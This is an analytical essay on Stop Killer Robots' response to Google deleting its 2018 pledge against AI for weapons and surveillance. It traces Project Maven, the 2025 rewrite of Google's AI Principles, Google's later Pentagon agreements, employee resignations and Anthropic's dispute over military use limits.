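# Stop Killer Robots' response to Google dropping its weapons pledge in 2025

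## What Google promised in 2018 and removed in 2025

On 4 February 2025 Google rewrote its AI Principles, the published rules for its work on artificial intelligence, and removed its 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of non-governmental organisations, accused Google's owner, Alphabet, of reneging on its pledge and called on political leaders to regulate AI in weapons through international law. Google had made the pledge after its staff protested against a Pentagon contract for a programme called Project Maven.

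### The campaign and its terms

Stop Killer Robots formed in October 2012 and launched publicly the following year. Human Rights Watch coordinated it until 2021, according to the campaign's *About Us* page. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025* lists 301 member organisations in 76 countries at the end of that year. It also reports about 1.2 million Swiss francs in donations and grants from August, when the campaign began operating as an independent association in Geneva, to December. A steering committee of member organisations sets the campaign's strategy. The annual report lists nine committee members, while the campaign's website lists twelve. The nine include Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Dutch peace group PAX and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a body of scientists, lawyers and ethicists.

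Stop Killer Robots' main goal is a new treaty to prohibit and regulate autonomous weapons, with a ban on systems that target people. Diplomats call such a treaty a legally binding instrument. States have discussed one mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the CCW expert group's mandate as developing a "set of elements of an instrument".

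An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. According to the Red Cross (ICRC) paper *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law*, someone launches the weapon, and it strikes when its sensor readings match a generalised "target profile". The person who launched it does not choose the specific target, and may not know what the weapon will hit, or exactly when or where. Some loitering munitions, small aircraft that circle over an area until they find something to dive into, work this way. *Loitering munitions* (Bode and Watts, 2023) discusses them as weapons that can apply force automatically based on sensor data.

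A decision-support system is software that suggests or ranks targets for people who then decide whether to attack. The example Stop Killer Robots cites most is Israel's Lavender, which reportedly recommends individuals as targets based on their communications patterns, their social media connections and how often they change address. The campaign accepts that Lavender is not an autonomous weapon but still objects to it, partly because of automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's suggestions. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, likewise found that both decision-support systems and autonomous weapons affect the human role in targeting decisions. In 2025 the campaign formally expanded its work to include decision-support systems, though its treaty demand still concerns autonomous weapons.

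In both cases, the campaign wants to protect meaningful human control, its standard for the use of force, under which a person understands an attack, decides on it and is accountable for it. An officer who approves a list of names without any means of checking them has formally made a decision but would not meet that standard.

These terms matter for Google because Project Maven was never an autonomous weapon. Stop Killer Robots now lists Maven and Lavender as target-recommendation systems, which do not meet the definition of a weapon.

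### Project Maven and the protest of 2018

The US military's drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. On 26 April 2017 the deputy defense secretary, Bob Work, created Project Maven by signing the Department of Defense memo *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). He ordered a new team to apply computer vision to drone footage, starting with footage from the war against Islamic State. The software would detect objects in the video, classify them and alert an analyst.

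Colonel Drew Cukor, the team's chief, described the plan at a technology conference that year. The first algorithms would look for 38 classes of object, and Cukor hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. The Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End* quotes Cukor as saying that "AI will not be selecting a target" in combat "any time soon", but also that people and computers would together "increase the ability of weapon systems to detect objects". The quarrel inside Google was in effect about which of these remarks described the project better.

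Google won its Maven contract in September 2017. Working through a Virginia contractor, ECS Federal, helped keep Google's name out of view until Gizmodo and The Intercept revealed the deal in March 2018. Executives played it down as a $9 million contract, but The Intercept (2018) reported that the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year.

Google publicly described the work as "non-offensive". After the campaign wrote to the company that March, Google told it in a statement that the technology flagged images for human review, ran on open-source object-recognition software available to any cloud customer, and would save lives. Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, assured staff that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons.

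Greene's assurance did not persuade thousands of employees. In an open letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, they granted that it ruled out "a narrow set of direct applications", but argued that Google was building the technology for the military, which could easily use it to help with those tasks after delivery. They also rejected the defence that Microsoft and Amazon were taking part too. They demanded that Google cancel Maven, and that it publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* reprints the letter in full.

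About 3,000 people had signed the letter when it became public in April, and more than 4,000 had signed by June. Around a dozen employees resigned, and more than a thousand academics signed a separate petition. Stop Killer Robots had concerns similar to the employees'. Its *Google, other companies must endorse ban* warned that software that identifies objects could quickly become software that identifies targets, and called for human control over identifying and selecting targets as well as firing at them.

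On 1 June 2018 Greene told cloud staff that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019 and that there would be "no follow-on to Maven". But Google kept working on Maven until the contract ran out, and The Intercept's sources said that the company had made no commitment to turn down other military AI work. Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) noted that Greene's division was then bidding for a much larger contract, the Pentagon's multibillion-dollar cloud deal known as JEDI.

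### What the 2018 pledge covered

Pichai published the AI Principles six days later, on 7 June. Google called them "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". They set out seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias and testing for safety. A separate section, headed "AI applications we will not pursue", is the 2018 pledge. In it, Google promised not to design or deploy AI in four areas.

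The weapons clause covered weapons, along with any other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or to "directly facilitate" their injury. The surveillance clause covered technologies that "gather or use information for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms". Another clause covered technologies whose purpose violated widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. The remaining clause, on technologies likely to cause "overall harm", allowed exceptions where Google believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

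Google said directly below the list that it would keep working with governments and the military in many other areas, including cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. It also said it would actively look for more.

The employees had wanted Google out of "warfare technology" altogether, but Google gave up only weapons. The pledge may not even have ruled out Maven, whose stated purpose was to sort video for intelligence analysts. One can argue that finding a truck in drone footage facilitates injury to whoever is in the truck, but the words "principal" and "directly" in the pledge left Google a good deal of room to disagree. Castelino (2018), in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*, an article for the Arms Control Association, also judged it unclear whether the principles would keep the company from programmes like Maven.

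In another respect, the pledge went further than the campaign's request. Stop Killer Robots had asked Google to stay out of fully autonomous weapons and to endorse a treaty against them. Google's principles did not endorse a treaty, but their weapons clause applied regardless of how autonomous a weapon was. It would have covered an AI aiming aid for a gun fired by a soldier as well as a loitering munition.

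Google also allowed for changes to its pledge. In a PDF edition of the old text, *AI Principles*, the list of excluded applications ends with a warning that "this list may evolve" as the company's experience deepens.

### What replaced it

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, announced the new version in a post about the company's annual responsibility report, Google's *Responsible AI*. They cited global competition for AI leadership and the need for democracies to lead it. They did not mention that the list of excluded applications was gone. Love, Solon and Alba (2025), in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, established the deletion for Bloomberg from screenshots of the earlier page. (The campaign dates the change to 5 February. Google's own note on its 2018 post has the 4th.)

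Google's current text, *Our AI Principles*, has three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. It compares with the 2018 version as follows.

| 2018 | February 2025 |
|---|---|
| No AI for weapons, or for other technologies chiefly meant to injure people | No counterpart |
| No AI for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms | No counterpart, apart from a general line on promoting privacy and security |
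| No AI whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights | "Appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", meant to keep the work in line with user goals, with social responsibility and with international law and human rights |
| No AI likely to cause overall harm, unless benefits substantially outweigh risks | AI "where the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks" |
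| AI under "appropriate human direction and control", with chances for feedback, explanation and appeal | Human oversight and feedback mechanisms, without explanation or appeal |
| Four factors for judging a use: its purpose, how unique the technology is, its scale, and Google's own role | No counterpart in the principles; the announcement keeps one question, whether the work needs custom development or general-purpose technology |

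Google removed the weapons and surveillance clauses entirely. It kept almost all of the clause on overall harm, which had always called for weighing harms against benefits. In 2018, Google also said it would not build technology whose purpose broke principles of international law and human rights. In 2025, those principles became one of several things that Google's internal procedures should "align with". The first item on that list is "user goals", which may well include finding people to attack when the user is an army.

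The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) called the new principles' reference to international law and human rights "almost meaningless". That is a little harsh, because Hassabis and Manyika made a firmer commitment in their post, writing that Google's work would "stay consistent with" both, and noted that Google's terms of use still prohibit illegal uses. But most weapons are legal. International law forbids some weapons and many ways of using the rest, but an army that fires an ordinary missile at an enemy tank breaks no law. The 2018 pledge ruled out work on lawful weapons as well as unlawful ones, which a promise to respect the law does not do.

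The 2025 text also makes it harder for an outsider to check whether Google has kept its commitments. If a reporter learned that Google had trained a model to guide missiles, that fact would have been enough to show that Google had broken its 2018 pledge. Under the 2025 text, the reporter would also need to find out what oversight Google applied, what its due diligence found and how its managers weighed the benefits against the risks, and those records belong to Google. Even with the records, the reporter might find no breach, because Google could review the project carefully and still approve it.

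The contrast between the two texts is weaker for a borderline project such as Maven, since the old wording also required judgement about what counted as a "principal purpose". Google wrote both texts and could amend either one whenever it liked. Human Rights Watch (2025) acknowledged that it was unclear how far Google had followed the old principles in practice, but noted that its workers had at least been able to cite them when they objected to a project. The new text contains no commitment on weapons that workers could cite.

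## The campaign's case against relying on company promises

Stop Killer Robots responded to Google's change with a single page on its website. The page is mostly about the dangers of military AI and gives less space to why a company's promise cannot contain them, although that is the point Google's reversal supports.

### The February 2025 statement

The campaign did not set out its argument in numbered steps. Put in order, and as strongly as the text allows, the argument is this:

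1. Armies already use AI to help choose targets, with terrible results for civilians.
2. When a leading AI company opens itself to weapons work, more such systems become likely.
3. Google promised in 2018 to stay out of weapons, and in 2025 it withdrew the promise by its own decision. Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had withdrawn similar restrictions in 2024.
4. A company's promise therefore protects people only while the company chooses to keep it.
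5. So governments should regulate AI in weapons through international law.

The campaign states every step of this argument except step 4, which readers have to supply to conclude from Google's conduct that law is needed.

The campaign warns that military AI could escalate a conflict unintentionally, leave nobody accountable for a decision, or be hacked by an enemy. It also considers military AI incompatible with international humanitarian law, the law on the conduct of war, and expects more civilian harm as people lose meaningful human control. Its other concerns are algorithmic bias, "digital dehumanisation" (its term for reducing people to data) and an arms race that makes wars easier to start.

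Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks, explains how AI targeting software can weaken civilian protection and accountability. Before an attack, commanders have to verify that the target is military and weigh the likely harm to civilians. Software that proposes targets faster leaves less time to check each one. During a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025, British forces tried out a prototype called Project ASGARD. Its backers said it cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes. Human Rights Watch argues that an army that chooses this pace cannot use lack of time as an excuse for skipping precautions. Accountability also suffers because operators often cannot see what a recommendation is based on, so they have no way to spot a bad one. Sometimes this is because the supplier keeps its methods secret.

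The campaign cites Gaza as evidence. The Israeli military has used the decision-support systems Lavender and Habsora there. Habsora, also known as the Gospel, reportedly proposes buildings to strike. Human Rights Watch has documented four digital tools that Israeli forces use in Gaza and found that they rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. Both organisations have good grounds for alarm, though it is hard to separate the harm caused by software from the harm caused by an army's own decisions about how much to bomb and how many civilian deaths to accept.

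Gaza also fits poorly as an example in a statement about Google. The campaign does not say that Google built either system, and the Israeli military was using both while the 2018 pledge was still in force. This supports the case for law, because one company's promise does not restrain other suppliers or an army that writes its own software. But it weakens step 2, because if armies could get such systems while Google had a rule against weapons work, ending that rule may make little difference. The campaign asserts that decisions by Google and the other companies make similar systems more likely, but offers no evidence of how much more. Some effect is plausible, since few companies can match Google's models and computing power.

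The campaign's comparison with Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI is broadly right. A newsletter article, *Google revises AI principles, lifting ban on weapons and surveillance applications*, also reports that all three removed restrictions on military uses in 2024. But the campaign makes the companies sound more alike than they were. In February 2026 Anthropic was still refusing to let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). Even so, four major American AI developers loosened their rules in little more than a year, each on its own authority. This supports step 4 better than Google's reversal alone, which might have been an isolated decision.

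### What the campaign does not claim

The campaign clearly believes that company promises are unreliable and that law is needed, but it does not say that only an international treaty can constrain companies. The top of its page asks for international legal frameworks, as expected from an organisation whose purpose is to win a treaty, but the campaign can consider a treaty necessary and still think other measures work. The page ends with "we need regulation", which could include a national statute or a government's rules for buying software.

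Stop Killer Robots seems to think that tech workers, not only states, can restrain a company. It writes that they "have a history of successfully opposing unethical uses of technology", credits Google's staff with helping to end the company's part in Project Maven, and offers to support workers who want to resist Alphabet's new policy.

The workers' record is mixed, though. Their protests in 2018 ended a contract and soon afterwards won a written pledge, but Google's management deleted the pledge six years and eight months later. Staff can evidently change what a company does, but they have to keep up the pressure, whereas a law stays in force after the people who fought for it have moved to other jobs. The campaign did not make this argument. It praises worker protest and calls for regulation on the same page without saying how the two are connected. It also does not explain how a treaty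 between states would bind a company, or whether a treaty on autonomous weapons would cover everything in the pledge that Google deleted.

### Dealings with Google in 2018 and 2019

In March 2018, the month the press revealed the Maven contract, the campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham, wrote to Pichai and to Sergey Brin, the president of Alphabet. She invited Google to publicly support a legally binding instrument against fully autonomous weapons, and recommended that the company adopt a policy of never working on their development or acquisition (Stop Killer Robots, 2018). She cited Pichai's statement that January that "countries need to demilitarize AI", and DeepMind's statement to a UK parliamentary committee in 2016 that it supported a ban by treaty.

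By May, Google still had no public position on autonomous weapons, and Stop Killer Robots warned that "issuing ethical principles means little if a company fails to act" on the problems of military AI. The campaign mainly wanted political action, and wrote that responsible companies should publicly support the calls for a treaty.

When Google published its principles in June, its staff forwarded the text to Wareham and thanked the campaign for its input. The campaign recorded this neutrally at the foot of its May post, but its tone soon became warmer. Its *Report on Activities 2018* listed the pledge among the year's highlights and noted that it had followed employee protests and consultations with Wareham. *Rise of the tech workers*, a campaign post from early 2019, urged other companies to "follow Google's example", stay out of fully autonomous weapons and support a ban treaty, although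 Google itself had not backed one.

The praise had some basis. The campaign noted in the same post that Google decided in October 2018 not to bid for the Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract, reportedly because it was concerned the work would conflict with its principles. Google seems to have given up a chance at the contract because of a promise it could revoke at any time, so it was too dismissive to say that such a promise "means little."

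The campaign also had reason to court companies. Google made its pledge within three months of Wareham's letter, while states discussed autonomous weapons throughout 2018 and agreed only to keep talking, as the campaign complained in its report for that year.

In 2019, PAX, a member of the campaign's steering committee, asked 50 companies from 12 countries about their activities and policies for a survey called *Don't be evil?*. It rated them on three criteria, listed in PAX's *Major Tech Companies may be putting world at risk from Killer Robots*: whether a company develops technology relevant to lethal autonomous weapons, whether it works on relevant military projects, and whether it has committed not to contribute to such weapons. PAX rated seven companies "best practice", 22 "medium concern" and 21 "high concern". Google was one of the seven, and PAX wrote that it "leads the way" among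 large technology companies. PAX placed Amazon and Microsoft among the highest-risk companies. The campaign promoted the survey on its website, where Stop Killer Robots' *Don't be evil?* credits Google with "positive steps".

PAX rated Google on the company's own statements, relying on the wording of the 2018 pledge and on a survey reply in which Google said it had set up a formal review process and conducted more than 100 reviews. A company needed a clear commitment to earn the top rating, and one with relevant technology and military projects fell into the bottom group without it. Deleting a sentence, which is roughly what Google did in February 2025, could therefore move a company with military work from the best category to the worst.

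PAX's *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and the tech sector* recommended stronger measures. It suggested that companies have an ethics committee assess each project and that their contracts bar customers from using the technology in lethal autonomous weapons. Unlike a principle on a website, a contract clause at least gives the company a claim against a customer who ignores it.

The 2025 statement mostly continues the campaign's earlier position. The campaign wanted a treaty before Google made its pledge, kept asking companies to support one afterwards, and never treated the pledge as a substitute. But its interest in company policy changed. In 2018 and 2019 it asked companies for public commitments and held up Google as a model, while in February 2025 it did not ask Google to restore the pledge.

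The campaign also misdated Google's change by a day and placed Wareham's letter in 2019, a year late. The wrong year understates the campaign's role, because the letter actually came before Google's pledge and may have helped bring it about. The campaign also recalled only Wareham's request for a company policy, although her request for treaty support would have suited its argument better.

### Coalition members and later statements

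Two other organisations on the steering committee responded on 6 February 2025, and both called for legal regulation. Human Rights Watch wrote in *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) that voluntary guidelines were no substitute for "regulation and enforceable law", and predicted a race to the bottom. It added that human rights law already applies to AI, and that companies have responsibilities under the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights.

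In *Google's Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025), Amnesty International researcher Matt Mahmoudi dismissed the "facade of self-regulation" and called on states to pass binding rules, but he also told Google to reverse the change urgently. This position is more complete than the campaign's, because laws take years and a restored pledge might do some good in the meantime, even if Google could delete it again.

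The campaign has since applied the same reasoning to governments. In February 2026, officials met in A Coruña, Spain, for the REAIM summit on responsible military AI. Two earlier summits had ended in non-binding documents, and Stop Killer Robots (2026) demanded "laws – not guidelines" and called the expected outcome unenforceable. The campaign evidently objects to any rule that its author is free to ignore, whether a company or a government wrote it.

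Later that month the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's limits and signed a deal with OpenAI. Human Rights Watch concluded that governments should strengthen the draft treaty on autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on risks from AI, argued more sharply than Stop Killer Robots had against relying on companies. In the *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War's ultimatum* (2026), Tegmark, the institute's chair, wrote that people's safety and rights must not be "at the mercy of a company's internal policy" and asked lawmakers to write the red lines into law. He did not claim that only a treaty would suffice, and he commended Anthropic and OpenAI for defending human control.

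The campaign made its strongest demands of companies in June 2026, when it and 136 other organisations signed Access Now's *Joint statement on AI in warfare*. Dozens of Google and Google DeepMind employees signed as individuals. The statement appears to be the campaign's only public comment to mention Google's Pentagon work that year. The signatories cite Google's contract to develop prototype AI for the Pentagon, and an open letter in which more than 560 employees urged the company to keep its AI out of classified military operations. They call on companies to refuse contracts with armies that may be violating international law, and to stop selling decision-support systems for targeting people. They also want companies to withhold language models from military decision-making until meaningful human control and real accountability are possible.

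In February 2025 the campaign had complained that a company can change its mind. The signatories give a further reason to distrust promises, arguing that once a company has signed a military contract, it may have little say over how the customer uses its products. If they are right, even a company that means to keep its word may be unable to, and the safest time to refuse is before signing.

The signatories ask states to halt the use of AI in targeting and to disclose what they are using now, but they do not demand a treaty. Since the campaign signed the text, it presumably believes that measures short of a treaty can restrain a company. In the same month, Human Rights Watch joined the campaign's call for an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions. The moratorium would last until, among other things, no system ran at a speed or scale beyond what its users could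 follow. Human Rights Watch treats the moratorium as separate from the treaty on autonomous weapons, which it also wants.

### Investors, and Google's place in the campaign's work

The campaign has also approached investors, mainly to win their support for the treaty. In the third quarter of 2025, Stop Killer Robots and Etica Funds, an Italian ethical investment firm, launched a statement through which investors can back a new legally binding instrument. The campaign also presented the statement at a conference of the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, which brings together faith-based and other investors. In its account of this work, the campaign does not mention asking investors to pressure Google or any other named company.

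The campaign's wider remit could bring it closer to companies like Google. It has begun to look at what it calls "the pipeline of harm", in which personal data collected without consent can end up in an algorithm that selects people as targets. Technology companies hold much of that data and sell much of the computing power, so they matter more to this work than to a treaty on weapons made mostly by other firms.

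Stop Killer Robots' annual report for 2025 does not mention Google or Alphabet. It covers UN meetings in Geneva and New York, pledges from 41 parliamentarians in eight countries, a letter to the new pope, and public events from Paraguay to Finland. The campaign's executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, writes that the lack of regulation has let "states and companies" develop and deploy these technologies "with minimal constraint", but she names no company. Although Google's reversal gave the campaign a vivid example for an argument it was already making, by its own account the treaty talks took far more of its attention that year.

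## Google's defence and its conduct since the change

In their post, Hassabis and Manyika gave reasons for rewriting the AI Principles as a whole but did not defend deleting the 2018 pledge. Readers have to infer Google's case for the deletion from those general reasons.

### Google's case

Much of Google's case rests on how AI had changed. In the Google post, the two executives described it as a general-purpose technology that billions of people used. This matters more for the pledge than they spelled out, because the weapons clause depended on a technology's "principal purpose". That purpose is easy to state for missile guidance software but hard for a large language model, since the same model may draft a school newsletter and summarise an intelligence report.

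If the product has no particular purpose, the company has to judge the customer and the job instead. Hassabis and Manyika promised that Google would do this by asking whether the benefits of specific work substantially outweighed the risks, and whether the work needed custom research or technology that was already widely available. They did not explain the second test, but presumably a company adds less to an army's power by selling it what anyone can buy.

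They also pointed out that the G7, the International Organization for Standardization and individual democracies had published frameworks for AI. Google had based its latest responsibility report on one from NIST, the American standards agency. That framework does little to limit work on weapons, because it is a voluntary guide to managing risk and does not list things a company must not build.

The national security argument is more serious. Hassabis and Manyika wrote that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that "supports national security", among other aims. Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of Google's competitor Anthropic, was blunter in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, calling partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine "vital to the defense of democracy".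 If he is right, the 2018 pledge did harm, because it kept Google from helping a democracy under attack build even lawful weapons. Stop Killer Robots does not want to ban every weapon that contains AI, so it can hardly dismiss this argument.

The same argument is a much weaker defence of dropping the surveillance clause. The executives describe democracies that respect human rights, and such a democracy should have little use for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. They gave no reason for dropping the clause.

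At the AI summit in Paris the following week, Hassabis told Axios (2025) that AI becomes harder to keep safe the more its development turns into a race, and that rules work only when most nations agree to them. In the fuller version of the interview, Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), he also asked how anyone could stop "bad actors" from turning general-purpose technology to harmful ends. One can defend Google on the grounds that, if only common rules work, a single company that abstains gives up business and achieves little. But the need for common rules is also why the campaign wants a treaty, and a company that loosens its own rules because of a race speeds up that race a little.

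### Hassabis's earlier support for a ban

Hassabis had once asked for such a common rule. In 2015 he signed an open letter, published by the Future of Life Institute, that called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. In its 2016 submission to the UK parliamentary committee, DeepMind, by then a Google company, called a ban by treaty "the best approach". In July 2018, a month after Google published its principles, Hassabis signed a second Future of Life Institute text, promising to take no part in developing lethal autonomous weapons and asking governments for laws against them.

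The 2025 change does not strictly contradict those commitments, which concerned only autonomous weapons. A company could drop its broader pledge and still support a ban. But Hassabis and Manyika did not repeat the call for a treaty in their post. They had argued that companies can rely on rules that others write, so they had good reason to ask for the one rule that Hassabis had already endorsed.

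Hassabis later told staff that the principles "haven't changed", according to *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, a July 2026 account by former DeepMind researcher Alex Turner. If Hassabis meant the 2018 principles, he was wrong. But Turner places the remark after Google signed a new agreement with the Pentagon in April 2026, so Hassabis may have meant that the agreement didn't change the 2025 principles. That would be true, although the 2025 principles contain no limit on weapons that the agreement could have broken.

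### The April 2026 agreement

Google was already doing military business before it dropped the pledge. In December 2022 it won a share of the Pentagon's $9 billion cloud contract, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability. In July 2025, five months after the change, it signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million to build prototype AI tools. The Intercept sued for the contract documents, and *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) found that the prototypes were to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", with uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed similar contracts. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched a chatbot service built on Google's Gemini model, and by March 2026 Google was supplying AI agents to the Pentagon's three million staff on unclassified systems.

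Nobody has shown that deleting the pledge caused any of these deals. The 2022 award suggests that Google could win large military contracts under the old rules. The 2025 contract would have been harder to justify under those rules, because some of the prototypes were for fighting wars. Google might still have argued that causing injury was not the principal purpose of any of them.

In April 2026 Google extended its Pentagon work to classified networks, where the military plans missions and analyses intelligence. A Google spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had amended its Pentagon contract to include API access, which lets the Pentagon's own software send requests to Google's models and receive answers. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) also reports that a Pentagon official confirmed the work would be classified. On 1 May the Pentagon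 named Google among eight companies with agreements for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

The terms of Google's classified contract are less certain, because the government had not released it when Biddle wrote in September. The best-known phrase, "any lawful government purpose", comes from press reports. In Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, an unnamed source used the similar phrase "all lawful use". The Information, a technology news site that broke the story, reported that Google had also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. OpenAI says it kept "full discretion" over its own safety settings.

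The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal* quotes a clause on the two most disputed uses, domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, including the selection of targets. Google's system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" either of them "without appropriate human oversight and control". If the wording is accurate, it is weak in several ways:

- "Should not" expresses an expectation. Lawyers who want to forbid something usually write "shall not".
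- The parties do not define "appropriate", so the oversight could fall well short of meaningful human control.
- The words about oversight may apply to surveillance as well as to weapons, in which case mass surveillance of Americans would be acceptable with somebody supervising it.
- The clause covers only domestic surveillance. The 2018 pledge had protected people anywhere.

Google's public position has the same weaknesses. Its spokesperson told Axios that the company stood by a "consensus" against using AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight".

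The claim that Google has no veto comes from its critics. Turner, who was still at DeepMind in April, posted that Google "can't veto usage". Andreas Kirsch, who resigned from DeepMind in October, told the BBC that Google "seems to have no right to control or veto" what the Pentagon does with its AI, and seems to have little view of that use. Both men made the claim under their own names, which gives it some weight, but Kirsch's "seems" suggests that he was inferring it. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026), which carries much of the BBC's report, includes Google's answer that it has "a consistent process for reviewing and entering these contracts". That process evidently includes its AI principles and acceptable-use policies. The answer describes what Google does before it signs a contract and doesn't address the critics' point about what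 happens afterwards.

The agreement is therefore hard to reconcile with the defence Google gave in 2025, when Hassabis and Manyika promised to weigh specific work. A contract for any lawful purpose is a single decision about uses that nobody has yet specified. Google probably cannot see the individual cases as they arise, because classified networks have no connection to the public internet. It could still have judged the Pentagon a trustworthy customer overall, which is defensible but is not an assessment of specific work.

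It also leaves the law as almost the only restraint. For example, Amodei writes that the US government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He was explaining why Anthropic would not accept such terms, but the point applies equally to a company that has accepted them.

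### The drone-swarm contest

Google has withdrawn from at least one military project since it dropped the pledge. The Pentagon was running a $100 million prize contest for technology to let commanders steer swarms of autonomous drones with spoken commands such as "left". Google had advanced in the contest but told the government on 11 February 2026 that it was withdrawing. Its official reason was a lack of "resourcing". The Next Web reports that Bloomberg saw records showing the decision followed an internal ethics review.

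Google's withdrawal from the drone-swarm project is good evidence for its side of the argument. No law required the company to leave, and by then none of its own published rules did either. The old weapons clause might well have covered the project, so case-by-case review apparently led to the same result here as a fixed ban would have. The withdrawal also fits the test in the 2025 post, since a voice-control system for drone swarms is custom work, unlike access to Gemini.

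Outsiders could not have relied on Google's ethics review, which came to light only because reporters obtained records. In public, Google gave a different reason for refusing the drone project. It announced no rule against such projects, so nobody can tell whether it would refuse the next one. The Next Web also doubts that the distinction between custom and general-purpose work holds on a classified network, where the Pentagon could use Gemini for many of the drone project's intended purposes. It is unclear how well a general model would serve those purposes, and nobody has reported that the Pentagon has tried to use one for them.

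### Protest inside Google

According to The Next Web, more than 580 Google employees signed the letter asking Pichai to refuse classified work. They included over 20 directors and vice presidents as well as senior DeepMind researchers. A third of the signatories withheld their names for fear of retaliation. The signatories had anticipated the defence that contract language would prevent the worst uses, and argued that Google could not enforce such language on networks it cannot see into. They wrote that the only guarantee was "to reject any classified workloads".

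Staff sent the letter to Pichai on Monday 27 April. An unnamed source told Bloomberg that Google signed the agreement at four o'clock that afternoon. A larger protest in 2018 had persuaded the company to let Project Maven lapse, but this time the deal was almost complete when staff objected.

Several employees then left. One, a director, said that management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). Turner spent months urging stronger restrictions before he resigned (Kanchwala, 2026, *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*). Kirsch and Sofia Liguori followed in October. Liguori was a research engineer who had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power through electrical grids.

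Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, interviewed Liguori at length. Her doubts began with Project Nimbus, Google's contract to provide cloud and AI services to Israel, including its military. She stopped working the day after Google announced the classified agreement, using up her sick leave and holiday. She objected to helping build technology that "automatically makes it easier to escalate the brutality of war".

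None of these departures is known to have changed a contract. A DeepMind employee who stayed told the BBC anonymously that people at the start of their careers could fill the empty posts. Liguori said that her contract forbids her to criticise Google for the rest of her life, and several colleagues told the BBC that they were afraid to talk. Google replied that it has channels for raising concerns and strict policies against retaliation. There is less evidence in 2026 than there was in 2018 to support the campaign's hope that tech workers can restrain a company.

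### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic did not oppose military work. By Amodei's account, it was the first leading AI developer to put its models on the US government's classified networks, where they helped with intelligence analysis and operational planning. It excluded two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. These limits were far narrower than the pledge Google had dropped. Amodei accepted partly autonomous weapons and thought fully autonomous ones might prove "critical for our national defense". He objected that today's models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and offered to help improve the weapons' reliability.

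In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts include "any lawful use" wording. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that the Pentagon had threatened to drop Anthropic, to label it a supply-chain risk, and to force it to remove its safeguards under the Defense Production Act. He pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, since the Pentagon would be calling the company a danger while treating its model, Claude, as indispensable.

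The day after the refusal, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. In early March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days.

The government objected to a supplier deciding which uses were forbidden. A spokesperson quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* said that the Pentagon had "no interest" in the two uses at issue, mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons without human involvement. Emil Michael, the under secretary who made the case against Anthropic, wrote that an executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's role in a sensitive operation abroad raised doubts about whether the company might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that he had misunderstood the episode. Still,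 an army has some reason to worry about depending on a tool whose maker may object halfway through an operation, and an elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how to fight.

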